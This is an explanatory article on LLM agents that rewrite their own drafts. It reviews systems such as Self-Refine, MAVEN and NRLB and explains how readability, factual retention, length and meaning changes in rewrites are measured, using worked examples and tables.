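# Second rewriting passes by language model agents: effects on readability, facts and length

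## What a second rewriting pass is

A second rewriting pass is a step in which a language model rewrites text that a model has already written. Software that writes reports, literature reviews or long answers often includes such a step to make the text easier to read or to remove mistakes. The text before any rewriting is the *draft*. The model or agent that rewrites it is the *reviser*, whether or not it also wrote the draft.

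### Language models, agents and the reasons for a second pass

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Given a prompt, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and predicts again from all the text so far. It can write several pages this way. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a statement is true, and models sometimes produce false or misleading statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Candussio (2026), in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, attributes them mostly to training data that are incomplete, noisy, biased or out of date, and partly to unclear instructions.

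*Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) lists four parts of an agent: a language model with a defined role and task, a memory, a way of planning, and tools such as web search. Many agents in writing systems have fewer parts. A developer writes a separate instruction for each role (planner, writer, critic, editor), sends them all to the same model, and passes each role's output to the next. The editor in such a system may have no tools.

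The most practical reason for a rewriting step comes from long texts. Go, Ly and colleagues (2025), in *LiRA*, built a system that writes literature reviews. They feared that a model writing a whole review at once would cover its subject thinly, so their writer agent produces each subsection separately, at about 1,000 words each. The assembled review can repeat itself, contradict itself or change style between sections, so an editor agent then smooths the whole text. Anik, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation*, built a system that answers false health claims on social media with evidence from medical sources and the web. They expected so much evidence to overload readers, so they added a refinement agent to make the replies clear and concise. More generally, a model writes from beginning to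 end and cannot go back to change a sentence it has already written, but a second pass lets it revise the opening in light of the ending.

The idea spread in 2023 with two papers. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it using that criticism, a process now called self-refinement. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model write a short note on why it had failed a task, keep up to three notes in memory, and try the task again. Using this method, an agent built on GPT-3, a model since superseded, completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. Reflexion is a method for retrying tasks rather than polishing text, but later writing systems borrowed from both papers. Anik and colleagues cite Self-Refine as a precedent for their refinement agent, and Go and colleagues compare the way LiRA's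 agents store feedback to Reflexion.

### The pass as a function

In its simplest form a rewriting pass is a function that takes one version of a text and returns the next:

yₜ₊₁ = R(yₜ)

Here R is the reviser, y₀ is the draft and y₁ is the text after one pass. A single-pass system stops at y₁, while a repeated-pass system feeds y₁ back into R to get y₂, and so on. *AI4Reading* (2025) uses almost the same notation for a system that turns Chinese books into audio scripts. Its rewriting agent maps each draft to an "oral script" in simpler, more conversational language.

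Most real revisers take more than the text itself, so a fuller version is

yₜ₊₁ = R(p, yₜ, c)

where p is the instruction and c is whatever else the developer puts in front of the model. In Self-Refine, c holds the original request and the model's own criticism, along with all the earlier versions and the criticisms of those. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same general form for revision methods: one operation produces a critique of the current version, and another uses the critique to update it.

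The reviser has only p, yₜ, c and what the model learned in training. If the draft gives a date and the source document for that date is not in c, a reviser without a search tool can check the date only against what the model retained from training.

### Who revises, from what, and in what form

Three choices separate the designs in use: which model revises, what material it receives, and what it hands back.

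The model that wrote a draft can revise it with the history still in its prompt, as in Self-Refine. A developer can instead give the draft to a fresh copy, meaning the same model in a new conversation with no record of how the draft came about, or to a different model. The usual argument for a different model is that language models tend to favour their own output. Go and colleagues tried a different model as LiRA's reviewer, the agent that criticises outlines and sections and sends weak ones back to be regenerated. They replaced gpt-4o-mini with gemma3:4b, a small open model, and left the other agents unchanged. Scores hardly changed. Citation quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, went from 0.76 to 0.77 on one set of reviews and stayed at 0.73 on the other. This is weak evidence against self-preference because, as Go and colleagues note, their metrics could not measure the bias itself. They also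 replaced the critic, not the agent that rewrites.

The reviser's input probably matters more. A reviser that sees only the draft can judge grammar, flow and internal consistency, but it needs the sources to compare claims against evidence. Candussio's pipeline provides them for questions that need several documents. The same model proposes an answer, comments on whether it is right and then settles on a final one, with the relevant passages in the prompt at every stage. Extra material can also concern style. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026), which presents a method for imitating a particular author, gives the reviser four samples of the author's writing and a profile of the author's style, and forbids new facts. The samples do little to establish whether the draft is true.

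The third kind of material is criticism. *RefineBench* (2025), a benchmark for revision, separates guided refinement, where the model is told exactly what to fix, from self-refinement, where it is told only to revise and has to find the faults itself before repairing them. The two requests can look alike to a user, but models did substantially better with more guidance.

Most revisers return a whole new text. This is easy to build, but the model has to generate every sentence again, including those that needed no change, and it may not copy them exactly. A long text can also exceed the model's output limit. LiRA's reviews averaged 22,000 tokens, while its model could output at most 16,384 at a time, so the system detects when the edited text breaks off and prompts the model to continue.

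The alternative is a list of edits, which ordinary software can apply while leaving the rest of the text unchanged. *RLDE* (2026) trains an editor that picks out spans to change. *One Sentence, One Drama* (2026) describes a system for writing short dramas that falls between a full rewrite and small edits, revising scene by scene. Three independent models review the story, and another model settles the points in dispute, including which strengths the reviser must protect. The reviser then returns patches that rewrite the affected scenes and preserve the others. This limits where damage can happen, but a patch can still remove good material, so a final step goes back to the store of ideas and restores a few that the revisions had cut.

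### Fluency passes and correction passes

A fluency pass has the task of improving style and clarity while leaving the content unchanged. A correction pass has the task of finding and removing errors. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a draft contains this sentence:

*The Sydney Harbour Bridge, which it opened to traffic in the year of 1923, has a length which is 1,149 metres.*

A good fluency pass returns "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened to traffic in 1923 and is 1,149 metres long." The sentence is now easy to read but still wrong, because construction began in 1923 and the bridge opened in 1932. A correction pass would change the year and could leave the draft's clumsy grammar alone. The instruction "Do not change any facts" is unclear when the draft contains an error like this. A reviser that corrects the year during a fluency pass has disobeyed the instruction, although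 most readers would welcome the correction.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* warns that a wrong assumption can survive several rounds of refinement "even while the surface form improves". Better prose therefore doesn't show that anyone has checked the content.

Some correction passes have no sources to work from. One of the methods compared in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) is a simple pass in which the model revises its full answer by removing low-confidence claims or replacing them with vaguer, higher-confidence ones. "Opened in 1923" might become "opened in the first half of the twentieth century", which is true but less useful. This pass is meant only to improve accuracy, and the text may well read worse afterwards.

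Some systems give the two tasks to separate agents. *EMSDialog* (2026) describes one that turns ambulance patient records into realistic conversations between emergency workers, with a Refiner for realism and a Checker for facts. When the developers added the agents one at a time, the Refiner made the dialogues more realistic and varied while factuality held steady. The Checker improved factuality the most and raised groundedness, which is how well the patient record supports a dialogue, by 12.7%.

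Very often, however, one prompt covers both tasks. Singh and colleagues describe the standard "reflection" pattern as asking an agent to criticise its output for correctness, style and efficiency together. *GEIS* (2026), a method for generating long articles, uses a single audit stage to check structure, factual consistency, clarity, usefulness and fit to the audience. Combining the tasks saves a call to the model but makes the result harder to judge. Any change to a claim's meaning is a fault in a fluency pass, but in a combined pass a changed date may be a correction or a new error, and someone who has only the two versions cannot tell which.

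### The Stylist in MAVEN

The Stylist agent in *MAVEN* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) is a clear case of a fluency pass. MAVEN answers questions that need several steps of reasoning. For harder questions, a group of agents proposes answers, makes a plan and writes a draft. A Skeptic then raises questions about the draft, a Responder defends it, a Researcher checks the disputed claims, and a Judge accepts the draft, rejects it or orders a new plan. This loop runs for at most three rounds. By default, every role uses DeepSeek-V3.2, and the Researcher relies on the model's own memory, without outside search.

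MAVEN contains both kinds of pass. The Judge handles the correction pass. It receives the plan, the draft and the Researcher's report, and its prompt includes a field for a revised draft that fixes any problems identified in the report. The Stylist works on the draft after the Judge has accepted it. Its instruction describes it as a "final copy editor" who should improve fluency and readability "without altering any facts or logic". It receives only the draft and returns a complete new text.

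MAVEN does all its checking before the Stylist runs, and no agent compares the polished version with the accepted one. If the Stylist changed "may have contributed to" to "caused", no later step would catch the error.

The paper's experiments don't show whether this ever happens. Yao and colleagues run an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. They remove the agents that offer quick first answers, the agent that drafts from several perspectives, and the repeated rounds of checking. Cutting the rounds did the most harm to accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where it fell from 96.33% to 93.33%. Other experiments vary the number of rounds from one to six and swap the underlying model. No experiment removes the Stylist or compares the text before and after it. The Stylist is instructed to leave facts intact, but nobody has measured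 whether it does.

The gap also affects how to interpret MAVEN's good scores for explanation quality. One of the four scores, which a GPT-4o judge assigned, measures richness and structure, with 15 of its 100 points for a clear, organised layout. On OpenBookQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 alone scored 83.85 and MAVEN scored 96.10. MAVEN still scored 93.85 with the loop cut to a single round, so most of the improvement did not depend on repeated checking. The Stylist is prompted to format the text as well as polish it, so it may be one source of the improvement, along with the planning and drafting agents.

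Go and colleagues removed LiRA's editor, which does nearly the same job as the Stylist, and found that the editor had a "generally small but negative impact" on results, with slight gains in coverage and relevance. Anik and colleagues tested their refinement agent using Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. With their preferred prompt, the agent raised politeness from 0.79 to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Informativeness fell from 0.82 to 0.78, and factual accuracy barely changed, from 0.87 to 0.86. Their paper describes the full system as best on every measure, but these figures do not support that. With a prompt that made the model reason step by step, the agent raised politeness from 0.65 to 0.74 and informativeness stayed at 0.77, so an extra pass does not always make the text less informative.

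## Measuring readability, factual retention and length

A single rewriting pass can improve the readability of a text while it damages the facts, so a study of such a pass needs several measures. An invented example helps to keep them apart. The draft contains ten claims:

> The Harwick library reopened in 2019 after a £4 million renovation. Visits had been falling since 2011 but rose by 12% in the first year after it reopened. The longer opening times may have caused the increase. The council surveyed 300 visitors, not including children, and most had come to borrow books.

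A fluency pass might return this:

> The Harwick library reopened in 2019 after a £4 million renovation. Visits had been falling since 2011 but rose by 12% in the first year because of the longer opening times. The council surveyed 300 visitors, most of whom had come to borrow books, and plans to repeat the survey.

The rewrite is smoother, but it drops the limitation about children, presents a possible cause as definite and ends with a plan that isn't in the draft.

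### Readability: formulas, ratings and judges

The best-known readability formula is Flesch Reading Ease, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948. It uses only the average length of sentences and words:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher Flesch Reading Ease scores mean easier text. A score between 60 and 70 counts as plain English, and a score below 30 indicates text for university graduates. The Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level converts the same two averages into years of US schooling: 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59.

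| | Draft | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 62 | 54 |
| Sentences | 3 | 5 |
| Syllables (numbers read aloud) | 99 | 88 |
| Words per sentence | 20.7 | 10.8 |
| Syllables per word | 1.60 | 1.63 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level | 11.3 | 7.9 |

Both formulas show an improvement, and all of it comes from the shorter sentences, since the average word became slightly longer. Neither formula measures meaning, so changing 2019 to 2016 would leave both scores unchanged. Deleting text can even raise the Flesch score, and *RLDE* warns that an editor trained on readability alone may learn to cut words and clauses until the meaning is gone.

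*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers, scored from 1 to 5 for reading ease. The correlation with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.29 for Flesch Reading Ease and 0.16 for Flesch–Kincaid, the formula that researchers on plain-language summaries use most. Readers gave one summary, about a breath test for lung damage, an average of 4.05, while most formulas put it at university level. The summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and immediately explained it as a very serious lung disease. The formulas rate text with long words as harder to read, even when the words are explained.

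LLM judges (language models that score texts in place of human readers) matched the same ratings more closely. Five open models, all since superseded, reached correlations of 0.45 to 0.56. In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) found a similar ordering across five English datasets, and a count of difficult words did better on average than any of the well-known formulas. They also found that a judge scoring from 0 to 100 gave texts lower scores for containing numbers and names, so it could rate a revision that removed specifics as more readable.

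Comparing a text with its rewrite is a harder test of readability measures, because the two versions cover the same subject and differ mainly in style. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, tracked the eyes of 638 adults as they read newspaper articles. Each person read some paragraphs in the original and others in a version that language teachers had simplified. The simplification saved native speakers about 12 milliseconds per word and non-native speakers about 32. The researchers then tested whether the change in a readability score predicted the change in reading ease for the same passage. Formulas, commercial systems and LLM judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all predicted it poorly. Surprisal, which measures how unlikely each word is according to a small language model, tended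 to do best. Most of the readability methods performed better when the researchers let the content vary, which suggests that they partly measure topic.

A higher Flesch or judge score after a pass is therefore weak evidence that people will read the new version more easily. Human ratings are also limited because they record how easy a text seems, and a reader can find a text easy while misunderstanding it.

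### Splitting a text into claims

Measuring factual retention starts with a list of atomic claims, the smallest statements in the text that can be true or false on their own. For the library draft the list might be:

| | Claim in the draft | In the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Harwick library reopened in 2019. | Kept |
| 2 | The library reopened after a renovation. | Kept |
| 3 | The renovation cost 4 million pounds. | Kept |
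| 4 | Visits to the library had been falling since 2011. | Kept |
| 5 | Visits rose by 12% in the first year after the reopening. | Kept |
| 6 | Longer opening times may have caused the increase. | Altered: they caused it |
| 7 | The council surveyed visitors to the library. | Kept |
| 8 | The survey covered 300 visitors. | Kept |
| 9 | Most of those visitors had come to borrow books. | Kept |
| 10 | The survey did not include children. | Dropped |
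| – | – | Added: the council plans to repeat the survey |

Claim 5 includes the words "after the reopening", which the draft only implies, because each claim must make sense alone and keep the meaning it had in context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) lists this requirement among those for a good splitter. The claims must also cover every verifiable statement in the text, since nobody will notice if a rewrite drops a claim that was never listed.

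There is no natural point at which to stop splitting a text into claims. The same paper divides "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim per state, then shows that further splitting could produce "California exists". In the library draft, claim 6 presupposes that the opening times became longer, and counting that separately would give eleven claims. Some methods split less finely. The prompt in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) tells the model to keep several objects in one fact when they share a subject and predicate.

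Making claims stand alone also carries a risk, because the context a splitter adds can introduce errors. *TriQua* (2026) compared splitting methods on whether each claim was clear by itself and whether the text supported it. VeriScore, an existing method, produced the clearest claims, but the text supported fewer of them.

With the list in hand, the counting is simple:

factual retention = draft claims kept with their meaning intact ÷ all draft claims = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

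If the draft were split into eleven claims, retention would be 9 ÷ 11, or 82%, so retention figures are comparable only if the same method split the texts. The rewrite also contains ten claims (eight kept, one altered, one new). If the altered claim counts only as an alteration, one of the ten claims, or 10%, is an unsupported addition. A program that only checks whether each rewritten claim appears in the draft would flag the altered claim too and report 20%.

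A retention check has to test both whether the rewrite supports each claim in the draft and whether the draft supports each claim in the rewrite. Automatic checkers usually test whether one statement entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. "The longer opening times caused the increase" entails that they may have caused it, so a checker that tests only whether the rewrite supports the draft would count claim 6 as kept and report 90% retention. Only the reverse test finds the error, because the draft does not establish that the opening times were the cause. Testing only the first direction would also miss a change from "often" to "always".

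People disagree about such cases as well. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) gives human annotators a sensible two-way test, under which the meaning has changed if any possible evidence would support one version and not the other. By this test, replacing "20% better" with "25% better" changes the meaning. But the annotators are also told to accept a change from "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" as a shift of tone. Under that rule, the lost "may have" could be acceptable too. A retention figure is hard to interpret unless the study states whether losing a hedge counts as a change in meaning.

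### Net change in accuracy

Factual retention compares the rewrite with the draft, so correcting an error lowers retention. That is reasonable for a pass meant to improve fluency, but a pass meant to correct errors needs to be compared with the truth, using two rates. The fix rate *f* is the share of wrong claims that the pass corrects, and the damage rate *d* is the share of correct claims that it makes wrong.

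Suppose a share *a* of the draft's claims is correct. After the pass, the correct claims are those that were right and survived, *a*(1 − *d*), plus those that were wrong and got fixed, (1 − *a*)*f*. Subtracting the starting share *a* gives the net change:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *d*

Suppose a second pass fixes 40% of the errors in a draft and spoils 5% of the correct claims. In a draft with 100 claims, 70 of them correct, it fixes 12 of the 30 errors and spoils 3.5 correct claims on average, so accuracy rises by 8.5 percentage points. If 95 of the claims are correct, it fixes 2 of the 5 errors and spoils 4.75 correct claims, so accuracy falls by 2.75 points. The reviser is equally skilled in both cases, but the better draft has fewer errors to fix and more correct claims to spoil.

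The two effects balance when (1 − *a*) × *f* = *a* × *d*, which gives a break-even accuracy of

*a* = *f* ÷ (*f* + *d*)

If a second pass fixes 40% of a draft's errors and damages 5% of its correct claims, it breaks even when about 89% of the draft's claims are correct (0.40 ÷ 0.45). The pass helps drafts below that level and harms drafts above it. In general, if a fraction *a* of the claims is correct, the fix rate must be more than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) times the damage rate for the pass to help. For a draft that is 95% correct, that factor is 19, so a pass that fixes 40% of errors must damage fewer than about 2.1% of correct claims. The calculation assumes that both rates stay the same whatever the quality of the draft, but they may not, since the few errors left in a good draft could be the hardest to find.

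The formula also leaves out omissions and additions. Suppose the library's records support all ten claims in the draft, including the one with "may have". The rewrite makes one claim wrong, drops a correct one and adds an unsupported one. The formula counts only the first change, so it predicts that accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, but only eight of the rewrite's ten claims are supported. Omissions can also make a rewrite look better than it is, because a reviser that deletes every doubtful sentence, true or false, can produce a highly accurate text with much of the content missing. Evaluations should report retention and the number of additions alongside fix and damage rates.

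### Length and edit size

The length ratio is the rewrite's word count divided by the draft's. For the library text it is 54 ÷ 62, or 0.87, which looks like mild tightening. At the end of the passage, the rewrite drops a six-word clause ("although it did not include children") and adds an invented six-word sentence. These changes cancel out, so the ratio doesn't reflect them.

Normalised edit distance measures how much of the text a pass changed. It is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the draft into the rewrite, divided by the number of words in the longer text. Ignoring punctuation and capitals, the library rewrite takes 17 edits, which gives a distance of 17 ÷ 62, or 27%. The measure counts every edit equally, whether or not it changes a claim. In this rewrite, two edits change a claim by deleting "may have", while three split the long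 opening sentence without changing any claims. If the reviser had only changed the figure "12%" to "21%", the distance would have been 1 ÷ 62, or under 2%.

Larger edits tend to lose more content, but not always. In *VERVE*, Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2023) built a system that rewrites trainee counsellors' replies, and reported its edit rate and the share of key phrases it kept. The edit rate is a similar count of changes that can exceed 100%. The version that edited least had an edit rate of 29% and kept 74% of key phrases, while the one that edited most had a rate of 101% and kept 44%. Between these extremes, a version with a rate of 76% kept more key phrases (64%) than one with a rate of 50% (52%).

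### Why similarity scores miss small changes

Claim-by-claim comparison is slow, so many studies report a similarity score instead. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors indicates how similar the texts are. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that these models learn the meaning of words from the words around them. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" appear in nearly identical contexts, so they get similar vectors.

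High embedding similarity is nearly useless as a guarantee that two texts agree, because negation can leave the score high. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in the words "very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 after one was negated. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), three embedding models scored "History of diabetes" against "No history of diabetes" at 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97. The choice of model matters, but a study that reports only "similarity above 0.95" has not ruled out a reversed diagnosis.

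Embedding-based similarity measures can also miss differences between numbers. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, examined BERTScore, a popular measure that matches the embeddings of tokens. It gave a score of 0.97 to a pair of sentences reporting a 2% and a 20% revenue increase. It also rated "4%" and "40%" as more alike than "3.56%" and "4%", probably because the first pair shares a digit. When Huang and colleagues varied one number at random within a sentence, BERTScore ranked the nearest value above the farthest in 92% of cases. Across different sentences and with finer changes, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on physical quantities and found weak alignment with real size in all of them. Two widely used models rated 2.5 metres as more similar to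 7.5 metres than to 3 metres.

Adding many hedges to a document may barely change its embedding similarity to the original. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers to sound more or less confident. In the less confident versions, hedges such as "may" and "likely" rose from 1.5 to 13.6 per 1,000 words, but embedding similarity to the originals stayed at 0.998, partly because 72% of the sentences were unchanged. These versions scored lower, at 0.895, on AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency. That score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedges and words of emphasis from both texts, so the change in certainty had lowered it somewhat. Macharla Vasu and colleagues take the high scores as evidence that the scientific content survived. That is reasonable if certainty counts as style, but if it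 counts as content, the embedding score could not have shown its loss.

### How reliable are automatic fact checks?

Consistency scores such as AlignScore compare a text directly with its source and should work better than general similarity scores, but they may raise false alarms over harmless rewording or miss real changes. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested for false alarms by having GPT-4o rewrite summaries of stories, legal judgments and scientific papers in seven ways meant to preserve the facts, including paraphrase, simpler wording and logically equivalent negation. A reliable score should not change under such rewriting, but all six scores tested did to some degree. AlignScore dropped sharply on paraphrased legal summaries. MiniCheck was among the steadiest, though it was less reliable on the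 negations. An automatic check indicated that the rewrites were faithful, but no human confirmed this, so some of the alarms may have been justified.

Their results also show why such a score can't be read as the percentage of true claims. The method compares each summary sentence with the most similar sentences in the source and averages the results. For the same legal summaries, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when each retrieved source sentence came with two neighbours on either side. Because the score is an average, one sentence that goes from fully supported to fully unsupported in a 50-sentence text lowers it by only 0.02, less than many harmless rewrites do.

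*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested whether LLM judges miss the kind of edit in claim 6. Kaliutau planted one change of certainty, frequency or precision in each of 80 short passages, such as "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly". Four low-cost models then judged whether the meaning was the same, and every approval of an altered passage counted as an error. In the first condition, the planted change was the only difference. In the second, another model had also reworded everything around the altered sentence but kept that sentence word for word. The third used the same rewordings and added a short checklist to the judge's prompt, covering qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and causal claims.

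| Judge | Planted change alone | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

Three of the four judges caught most of the changes when nothing else differed. All of them did much worse when the rest of the passage was also reworded, as is normal after a fluency pass. The length ratio would not have revealed the changes, since the median rewording was 99% as long as its source. DeepSeek noticed the change in one reworded passage, calling it a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", but still approved the passage. It rejected the same passage when it had the checklist. The default instruction to look for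 preserved meaning apparently let the judge decide that the strength of a claim didn't matter.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Kaliutau found a possible second shift of meaning in 20 of 24 sampled rewordings, although an extra change should have made approval less likely. Gemma also wrote the rewordings that it later judged, and the test included no frontier model. The checklist raises a larger doubt. Kaliutau's harmless comparison texts changed only a heading, so the experiment did not measure how often a judge with the checklist would reject a good full paraphrase. GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of 77 even of these texts. A judge this strict is better used to flag sentences for a person to compare side by side than to reject rewrites automatically.

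## Gains in readability and reader preference

In many experiments, people have preferred a rewritten text to its draft, or the rewrite has scored higher on automatic measures. The best known are the Self-Refine experiments of 2023. Newer studies have reported similar gains for summaries, popular science articles and texts for language learners.

### Self-Refine step by step

In Self-Refine, a single model writes, criticises and rewrites, with no extra training. Madaan and colleagues gave it three prompts, each with a few worked examples, and ran them in a loop:

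1. The model receives a request and writes a draft.
2. The same model receives the request and the draft, and writes feedback. The worked examples show it how to name the phrase at fault and propose a fix.
3. If the feedback meets a stopping condition, or the loop has reached its limit of four rounds, the latest version becomes the output.
4. Otherwise the model rewrites the text, with the earlier versions and feedback still in its prompt so that it can avoid repeating a mistake, and the loop returns to step 2.

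In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the model first replies that the sport must be a great way to socialise and stay active. The model then criticises this reply for giving no information about the game and showing little understanding of the user. In its second reply, it mentions quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, and asks whether the user has played before.

The table gives the results for GPT-4, which was then one of the strongest models available and is now long superseded.

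| Task | Draft | After Self-Refine | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 25.4 | 74.6 | Comparisons won |
| Sentiment reversal | 3.8 | 36.2 | Comparisons won |
| Acronyms for titles | 30.4 | 56.0 | Comparisons won |
| Code readability | 27.4 | 56.2 | Variables with suitable names |
| Sentences with up to 30 required concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 | Coverage of the concepts |
| Code optimisation | 27.3 | 36.0 | Programs optimised |
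| Maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 | Problems solved |

Maths results hardly improved, and Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Output Critique* that the method lowered average accuracy on reasoning tasks with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

The dialogue figures appear to be the shares of head-to-head comparisons that the draft and the rewrite each won, rather than separate quality scores, because they add up to 100 for each of the three models tested. If the two versions had been equally good, each would have scored 50. GPT-3.5 has a higher "draft" score (36.4) than GPT-4 (25.4) because GPT-4's rewrites beat its own drafts more often, not because GPT-3.5 wrote better drafts. For sentiment reversal, the two GPT-4 figures add up to only 40, presumably because neither version won the other comparisons.

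The two largest gains also come from tasks quite unlike a fluency pass. In sentiment reversal, the model turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one or the other way round, so the rewrite is meant to change the meaning. In dialogue, as the table tennis example shows, the rewrite can add information, and a judge may prefer it for the new content rather than the wording. The judge was asked only which response was better in context, not whether the added statements were true.

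A test on code suggests that most of the gain from rewriting comes from feedback. ChatGPT's first attempts optimised 23.9% of programs. Rewriting raised this to 24.8% without feedback, 26.0% with general advice such as "improve the efficiency", and 27.5% with specific feedback, so rewriting alone produced about a quarter of the largest gain. Many fluency passes skip the feedback step and give the reviser only a general instruction.

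### Plain-language summaries

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested revision on prose more directly in *No Reader Left Behind*. Their system, NRLB, summarises biomedical papers, government reports, US bills and patents for general readers. An expert agent writes the first summary from a template. Three reader agents, imitating a fourth-grade pupil, a non-native speaker and a person with an attention deficit, then list unknown terms, missing context and confusing sentences. A checklist agent selects up to three problems of each kind, prioritising those that several readers reported. The expert proposes a fix for each, such as a five-word definition or a short explanation taken from the source, and an editor agent applies the fixes. The system runs this cycle of feedback and revision twice.

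The next table averages the results over the four kinds of document, with 500 of each. All three models have since been superseded. SummaC uses an entailment model to estimate how well the source supports a summary. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the summary shares with one written by a person.

| Model | Flesch–Kincaid grade | SummaC | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.9 → 10.8 | 46.4 → 62.3 | 43.3 → 38.4 |
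| Qwen3-8B | 19.5 → 12.4 | 39.2 → 49.0 | 40.8 → 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 → 15.1 | 45.4 → 48.0 | 46.2 → 40.6 |

With GPT-4o, the summaries went from postgraduate level to about an eleventh-grade level, while the consistency score rose by 16 points. This is encouraging because simplification often harms content. When Jung and colleagues asked the same model for a simpler version in a single prompt, it improved the readability scores by cutting information. NRLB's reviser works from a short list of problems and can consult the source, which makes cutting less necessary. The editor also seems to help. In a test whose starting scores match Llama's, SummaC rose by 1.5 to 6.3 points over two rounds with the editor, and by less than one point on any set without it.

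The factuality gain is less certain than it appears in the table. An entailment model can match a short sentence with one claim to a source more easily than a long sentence with four, so splitting sentences may raise SummaC scores without making the text more accurate. The falling ROUGE-1 scores could reflect lost content or just simpler synonyms.

An example in the paper contains both kinds of change. The first summary described a genetics experiment that combined "in vivo" blocking (in living cells or organisms) with "in vitro" binding tests (outside them). One round of revision removed both qualifiers. It helpfully explained what HeLa cells are, but it also changed "non-productive" forms of a molecule to "non-useful" ones. It kept "mutational minigene analysis" and "antisense morpholinos", so few fourth-grade pupils would understand much of the revised summary.

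People preferred NRLB's summaries to those of AgentSimp, an earlier multi-agent system. Three undergraduates who were not native English speakers compared 80 of them with AgentSimp's and chose NRLB's 72% of the time. Three elementary school pupils compared ten and chose NRLB's 62% of the time. These results provide little evidence about the value of the revisions, because people did not compare the summaries with NRLB's own drafts, which may already have been better than AgentSimp's summaries. In the automatic tests, Llama's unrevised first summaries had lower grade levels than AgentSimp's on all four kinds of document.

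### Articles and texts for language learners

*JRE-L* (Jiang, Shi and Luo, 2025) describes a system for science journalism and, unlike NRLB, includes a test that isolates plain rewriting. A journalist model turns the abstract of a scientific paper into a popular article. A reader model takes notes on the article and tries to explain its key terms, and an editor model looks for gaps in those notes and suggests changes. The journalist then revises. The reader is deliberately weak, with only 1.8 billion parameters against about 7 billion for the other two. When asked to rate readability directly, models gave similar ratings to an article that left a diagnostic test unexplained and one that described it plainly, though a human reader found the plain one more accessible. A weak reader model takes poorer notes on an unclear article, which helps the editor find the problem.

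The researchers averaged three readability formulas over three sets of papers, with lower scores for easier text:

| Version | Average difficulty |
|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-7B, single prompt | 12.73 |
| Journalist rewrites alone | 11.59 |
| Journalist and reader, no editor | 11.32 |
| Journalist and editor, no reader | 11.26 |
| All three | 10.69 |

If the single prompt is a fair stand-in for the journalist's first draft, rewriting without help produced more than half of the total gain. That share is much larger than in Self-Refine's code test, perhaps because a model can shorten sentences and replace long words, the changes that readability formulas reward, without being told where the problems are.

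Four people with postgraduate training also rated 20 articles on a five-point scale. In their own fields, they gave the full system 3.95 for readability and the single prompt 3.50. In unfamiliar fields, the scores were 3.65 and 3.35. The full system's revised articles also scored higher than the single prompt's for information and authenticity. GPT-4, writing in one pass, scored slightly lower than the full system on readability but higher on information and authenticity.

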